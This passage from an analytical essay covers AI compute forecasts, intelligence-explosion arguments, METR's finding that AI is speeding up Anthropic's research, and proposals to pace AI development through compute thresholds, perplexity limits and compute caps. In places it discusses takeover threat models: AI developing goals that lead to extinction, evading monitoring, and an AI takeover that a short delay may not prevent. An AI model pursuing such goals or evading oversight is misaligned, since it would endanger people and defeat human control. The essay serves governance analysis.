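The recent surge in time horizons suggests that rapid progress can also happen without unusually fast growth in compute, so an error in a compute forecast does not necessarily mean a similar error in the forecast probability of LEAP's rapid scenario.

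The equation also assumes that compute affects the danger only through capabilities, which may be wrong. A developer with abundant chips could run many more copies of a system with the same capabilities. But a system that needed enormous compute might be easier to control, because only a few companies could build it and governments would know where the chips were.

The acceleration pilot's condition was closer to one about inputs, since it used effective compute. But the survey measured effective compute by the economic value of models, so participants were also partly forecasting capabilities. Many of the experts took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split. Some of the remaining gap in their conditional forecasts could come from this difference in interpretation, and a condition that specified capabilities as well as the growth rate would help show how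 much.

### Control, adaptation and harm

Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main disagreements behind the gap in their study: how long AI would take to become far more capable than humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. Only the first is about the pace of progress, and it concerns the time after AI has matched humans at most cognitive work, so forecasts of compute up to 2030 are of little use for estimating it.

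The sceptics expect a long gap between powerful AI and AI dominance, partly because they see physical limits on what AI could do. Some argued that AI would need strong physical capabilities to do severe damage, and that humans would remain necessary for a long tail of tasks. Superforecasters in the acceleration pilot similarly doubted that even AGI would quickly double energy consumption, because building power stations takes time and people could intervene.

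Sceptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. Concerned participants thought of the many large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent species to be just as dangerous to us. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems behaving dangerously. In the XPT, people who gave high probabilities to one kind of global risk tended to give high probabilities to others, which suggests that a general sense of how fragile the world is influences forecasts about AI.

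Social influence may also matter. One of the most informative questions for each camp in 2023 was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would see a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. The result could also mean that people tend to believe what their friends believe.

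Expectations about society's response are easier to test. LEAP's experts disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose safeguards before AI could kill 10% of humanity. The median expert and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block or restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released both models.

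## How do arguments about catastrophe use growth forecasts?

People who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe often start from a growth forecast and add several further premises:

1. Effective compute will keep growing quickly.
2. AI systems will become more capable as it grows.
3. More capable systems will speed up AI research, including work on their own successors.
4. Safeguards and institutions will not keep pace.
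5. A catastrophe therefore becomes more likely.

A forecast of compute is direct evidence only for the first premise. The second also needs evidence about how capabilities respond to compute. That relationship can change, and it seems to have changed around when reasoning models arrived in 2024, when the best scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast. The third premise depends on how much extra progress additional research labour produces. The fourth is about governments, companies and safety researchers, so forecasts of compute are not evidence for or against it.

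Certainty about growth therefore adds only modest support for the conclusion. Someone who gives the first four premises probabilities of 80%, 80%, 50% and 60%, each assuming that the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all four hold at 19%. Becoming certain of the growth forecast would raise that chance to 24%. Even then, the argument shows only that a catastrophe is more likely, not how likely it is. LEAP's experts put the risk by 2100 at 10% even after rapid progress.

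### The case for an intelligence explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the argument its most developed quantitative form. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who would make the same contribution. Training compute grows 4.5× a year in their figures and algorithmic efficiency 3×, so effective training compute grows more than 10×. They assume developers could use all of that progress to run existing capabilities more cheaply, which would let the same chips run ten times as many AI researchers each year. Compute for running models also grows 2.5× a year, so

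*growth in AI research effort = 10 × 2.5 = 25× a year*

They leave out a further 3× a year from post-training, based on an informal estimate by Anthropic, which would raise the total to 75×.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, total research effort is twice the human amount. If AI's contribution grows 25-fold a year, the total would be 26 times the original human amount a year later. Two years before AI matched human researchers, it would have contributed only about 0.16% as much as they did, so total effort could look almost unchanged until shortly before it rose sharply. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

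They also write that AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort, based on yearly increases of 2,400% and 4%. The ratio is about 80 on a logarithmic scale, which is better for quantities that compound.

The tenfold yearly gain in running efficiency looks too high. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it with a 500-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level performance in under three years, but some of that fall came from better chips, which their 2.5× growth in compute already includes. One of their footnotes also gives a rule under which doubling running efficiency takes four times as much effective training compute. By that rule, tenfold growth in effective training compute would improve running efficiency only 3.2-fold. Combined with the 2.5× growth in compute, AI research effort would then grow 8× a year. That is still far faster than 4%, so this correction doesn't defeat the argument.

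It doesn't require current trends to last, either. The table shows MacAskill and Moorhouse's guesses for average yearly growth over the decade from 2025, with some rounding.

| Input | Current rate | No software feedback loop | With a feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 2× | 8× |
| Compute for running models | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
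| AI research effort | at least 25× | at least 12× | about 40× |

The feedback loop in the last column is a software intelligence explosion. Most inventions that help researchers don't start such a loop. For example, the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959 slightly sped up the development of the next photocopier by saving its designers trips to the library, but the effect died out almost at once. For the loop to keep going, each doubling of research effort has to at least double software performance, as in Tadepalli's model. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that it would.

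They expect plenty of room for algorithms to improve because language models learn roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people. This figure compares the 10^24 FLOP a brain might perform by adulthood with 10^29 FLOP for a future model that matches human abilities. If a model reached that level with 10^27 FLOP, the gap would be only a factor of 1,000. They also think the best possible algorithms are far more efficient than the brain, so improvement could continue past human efficiency.

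To support the fourth premise, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the technology of 1925 to 2025 arriving within ten years. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the decisions, thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier course. Institutions also have fixed schedules. The US drug regulator, for example, must give 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings, which may have delayed COVID vaccines. These examples make it plausible that decisions would get worse under time pressure, but they don't show how far safeguards would fall behind, especially if AI advisers helped people decide, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think they might.

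### Could a shortage of compute stop the feedback loop?

A loop can stall if some research tasks still need humans. In Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour could raise research output only to

*L × (1 − α)^(−2.6)*

where L is the output of the human researchers alone and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. When AI can do half the tasks, the limit is about six times the human output. At 90% it is about 370 times, because all the humans can concentrate on the remaining tenth.

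Tadepalli finds that capabilities are probably improving fast enough to keep raising this limit. In 80% of his simulations, the tighter constraint was efficiency, which determines how much AI labour a fixed stock of chips can supply. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations in the top fifth for speed of efficiency progress, and in none of those in the bottom fifth.

His model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the compute they need for experiments, which critics of the explosion argument consider the likelier bottleneck. How much this matters depends on whether extra thought can substitute for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which the two are equally important:

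*research output = √(labour × experiment compute)*

Ten times the labour with the same experiments then gives 3.2 times the output. If labour were a much poorer substitute for experiments, output might instead follow the harmonic mean of the two inputs, and ten times the labour would give only 1.8 times the output. No amount of extra labour alone could then more than double output.

### What METR found at Anthropic

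METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best available test of the third premise. METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

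Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If AI caused 80% of the speedup, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast under the main estimate and 1.3 times as fast under the lower one.

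Scores for unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress has been steady except for a single jump when Anthropic released Mythos, though METR had to withhold much of its other evidence. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see that pattern.

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Effective compute also grows through larger training runs, which AI has not sped up, so algorithmic progress must have accelerated by a factor of two to three. In her model, the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labour, so this acceleration takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to her estimate,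 though people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

METR's main estimate is that AI labour has already roughly doubled or tripled the rate of algorithmic progress. If that is right, experiments can't be as tight a bottleneck as the harmonic mean implies, whereas an overall speed-up of 1.3 would be compatible with a tight bottleneck. Either way, a one-time acceleration does not prove that the loop sustains itself. Cotra's warning that superintelligence could arrive within a year depends on the assumption that the acceleration compounds. METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, which supports this assumption but does not establish it.

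METR's other report from the same project, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows how far the third premise is from establishing the conclusion. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, though it also thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

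### Will growth slow down?

Some critics expect money, power or chips to run short, and the evidence on spending makes it unlikely that training compute can keep growing 5× a year to 2030. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume only 2.5× a year, in line with recent chip sales, so a slowdown would undermine their argument only if growth fell well below that rate.

Compute growth might slow if investors lose confidence. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario from 2025, disappointing progress stops developers from building anything larger than the clusters already under construction, and the most expensive cluster of 2030 costs $30 billion instead of $200 billion. Researchers would also run fewer experiments, which could slow algorithmic progress. A slowdown is therefore a stronger objection to arguments that rely on continued growth than a comparison of compute growth rates suggests. However, evidence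 from Anthropic suggests that AI labour may now be replacing some of the missing experiments.

### Capability gains may spread slowly

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve quickly but expect the effects on society to take decades. Companies have to turn methods into reliable products, and people and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit. Safety concerns slow adoption further in high-stakes uses such as medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor think this gives society time to adapt, and they favour policies that make society more resilient over restricting the technology.

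This is a good objection to inferring economic upheaval directly from a compute forecast. It is weaker against the third premise, because AI companies can use a new model in their own research immediately, without waiting for customers or regulators. The speed-up at Anthropic is an example of fast adoption in the only industry where the feedback loop requires it.

It is also unclear whether slow adoption reduces the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as limiting harm, while MacAskill and Moorhouse treat slow institutions as a source of danger. Who is right depends on the kind of harm. Slow adoption protects people if AI can kill millions only after armies and power companies have given it control of their systems. But if a small group can use a model to design a pathogen, slow adoption by hospitals and health agencies leaves people more exposed.

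### A delay is not a solution

Slower compute growth could postpone dangerous capabilities by several years without making them any safer. The value of the delay depends on what people do with it. If dangerous systems are five years away and adequate safeguards are eight years away, a two-year delay to the systems shortens the gap from three years to one, and a four-year delay removes it. But safety researchers may need to study advanced models to develop those safeguards, in which case slowing AI also slows the safeguards. A compute forecast can be used to estimate how long a delay might last, but it isn't enough to determine whether safeguards would be ready in time.

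### Compute thresholds

Some regulators have used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US rule on AI exports set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the government announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

Heim and Koessler point out practical advantages of compute thresholds. Developers can estimate compute before they train a model, cloud providers can verify it without seeing trade secrets, and small companies avoid the regulatory burden because they can't afford such large runs. No test of capabilities has all these advantages. Heim and Koessler recommend using thresholds as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination.

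As training runs grow, a fixed threshold catches more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the research group GovAI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI made projections for 10^26 under three scenarios:

| Scenario | Most expensive cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
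| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

These counts cover only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or were the best of their time. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, so a regulator who treated each version separately would have many more to examine.

The projections assume that developers will keep using more compute to make their models, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. A 10^26 threshold would therefore exempt them, even those that advanced the frontier. Yet it would cover xAI's Grok 3 from February 2025, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed that level. A 10^25 threshold probably covers most of the Claude models, but outsiders can't be sure because Anthropic gave only an upper limit.

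Updating the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because two reasonable goals require changing it in opposite directions. If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, a regulator who wants to catch every model above a fixed level of capability has to divide the threshold by three each year. A regulator who wants to catch only the largest runs has to multiply it by about five each year, if the historical trend continues. After three years, a threshold that began at 10^26 FLOP would be about 4 × 10^24 under the first policy and 1.25 × 10^28 under the second.

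Compute is becoming a worse measure of danger on its own, but it remains useful as a filter if regulators also have another way to catch efficient models, such as capability tests.

### Proposals to pace AI development

By late 2026 the debate had moved from identifying dangerous models to controlling how fast developers produce them. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed. It reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down. But Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*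 that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. The proposals below differ mainly in what they would measure.

### Limits on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that better prediction of text is the main source of new AI abilities. He published OpenAI's own scores for log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on log-perplexity limits that none of them will cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

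OpenAI scored 13 models since GPT-3.5 on code it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity on this code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. GPT-4.5 scored about 0.876. A fall from there to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate and less than 14 months at the new one. It would raise the typical probability a model gives the correct next token from 42% to 50%.

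This measure improves on raw compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. However, the acceleration may be partly an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts that this explains the result, but adds that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the scores may not account for that.

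Differences in how companies split text into tokens also make it hard to compare them. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so each of its tokens is easier to predict. If one company splits a text into 30% more tokens than another, a model that scores 0.90 with the second company's tokens would score 0.69 with the first's, despite being no better. OpenAI staff replied that developers can easily correct for this, for example by measuring error per character of text.

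It would be hard to stop developers from gaming a limit on pre-training perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be even easier to game. Larsen and colleagues conclude that perplexity limits would do some good, but less than other forms of pacing.

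### Several measures together

The most serious weakness of a limit on pretraining loss is that it ignores everything developers do after pretraining. Kaplan replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and arguing for a wider set of measures. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives examples of how loss and capability can diverge:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
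|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best, but o3 scores 12 points higher on capability because of reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan warns that a cap on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He would instead track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

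These measures are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to turn into a limit. METR used the same capability index at Anthropic, and its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so developers who had agreed not to exceed twice the old pace could dispute whether they had. Developers also get a capability score only after training the model, whereas pretraining loss gives some warning before reinforcement learning begins.

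In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects to any limit on finished models. Researchers could keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in place, so capabilities might jump once it was lifted or someone stole the algorithms. He prefers restricting research itself.

### Moving compute away from capabilities research

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose restricting how much compute companies use for research that makes AI more capable. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check the disclosures. The companies would then shift compute from this research to other uses. In an illustrative example, the research falls from about two thirds of a company's compute to 20%, while serving customers rises to 51%.

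In a companion post, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use it to agree on something more durable.

The growth of compute helps explain why the delay is so short. Cutting capabilities research from about 65% to 15% of a company's compute reduces the compute available for it by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grows 4× a year, capabilities research would have its original amount back after about 13 months. The same cap would cause a longer delay if compute grew more slowly. At 2.3× a year, which OpenAI's long-range power target implies, recovering that amount would take 21 months.

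Auditing is the weak point. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be robust enough if companies tried to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of all compute, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%, two fifths more than the cap allows. Auditors would also have to decide which research counts as improving capabilities, even though some work can make a model both safer and more useful.

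Another option is a deployment lag, under which a company could use only models at least several months old for its AI research. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, prefers limits on internal use to a compute cap. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as equally good or slightly better, and suggests combining the two because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has longer-lasting benefits. Either policy would require auditors to know how companies use their compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a company could otherwise break almost any restriction on research by using unmonitored chips.
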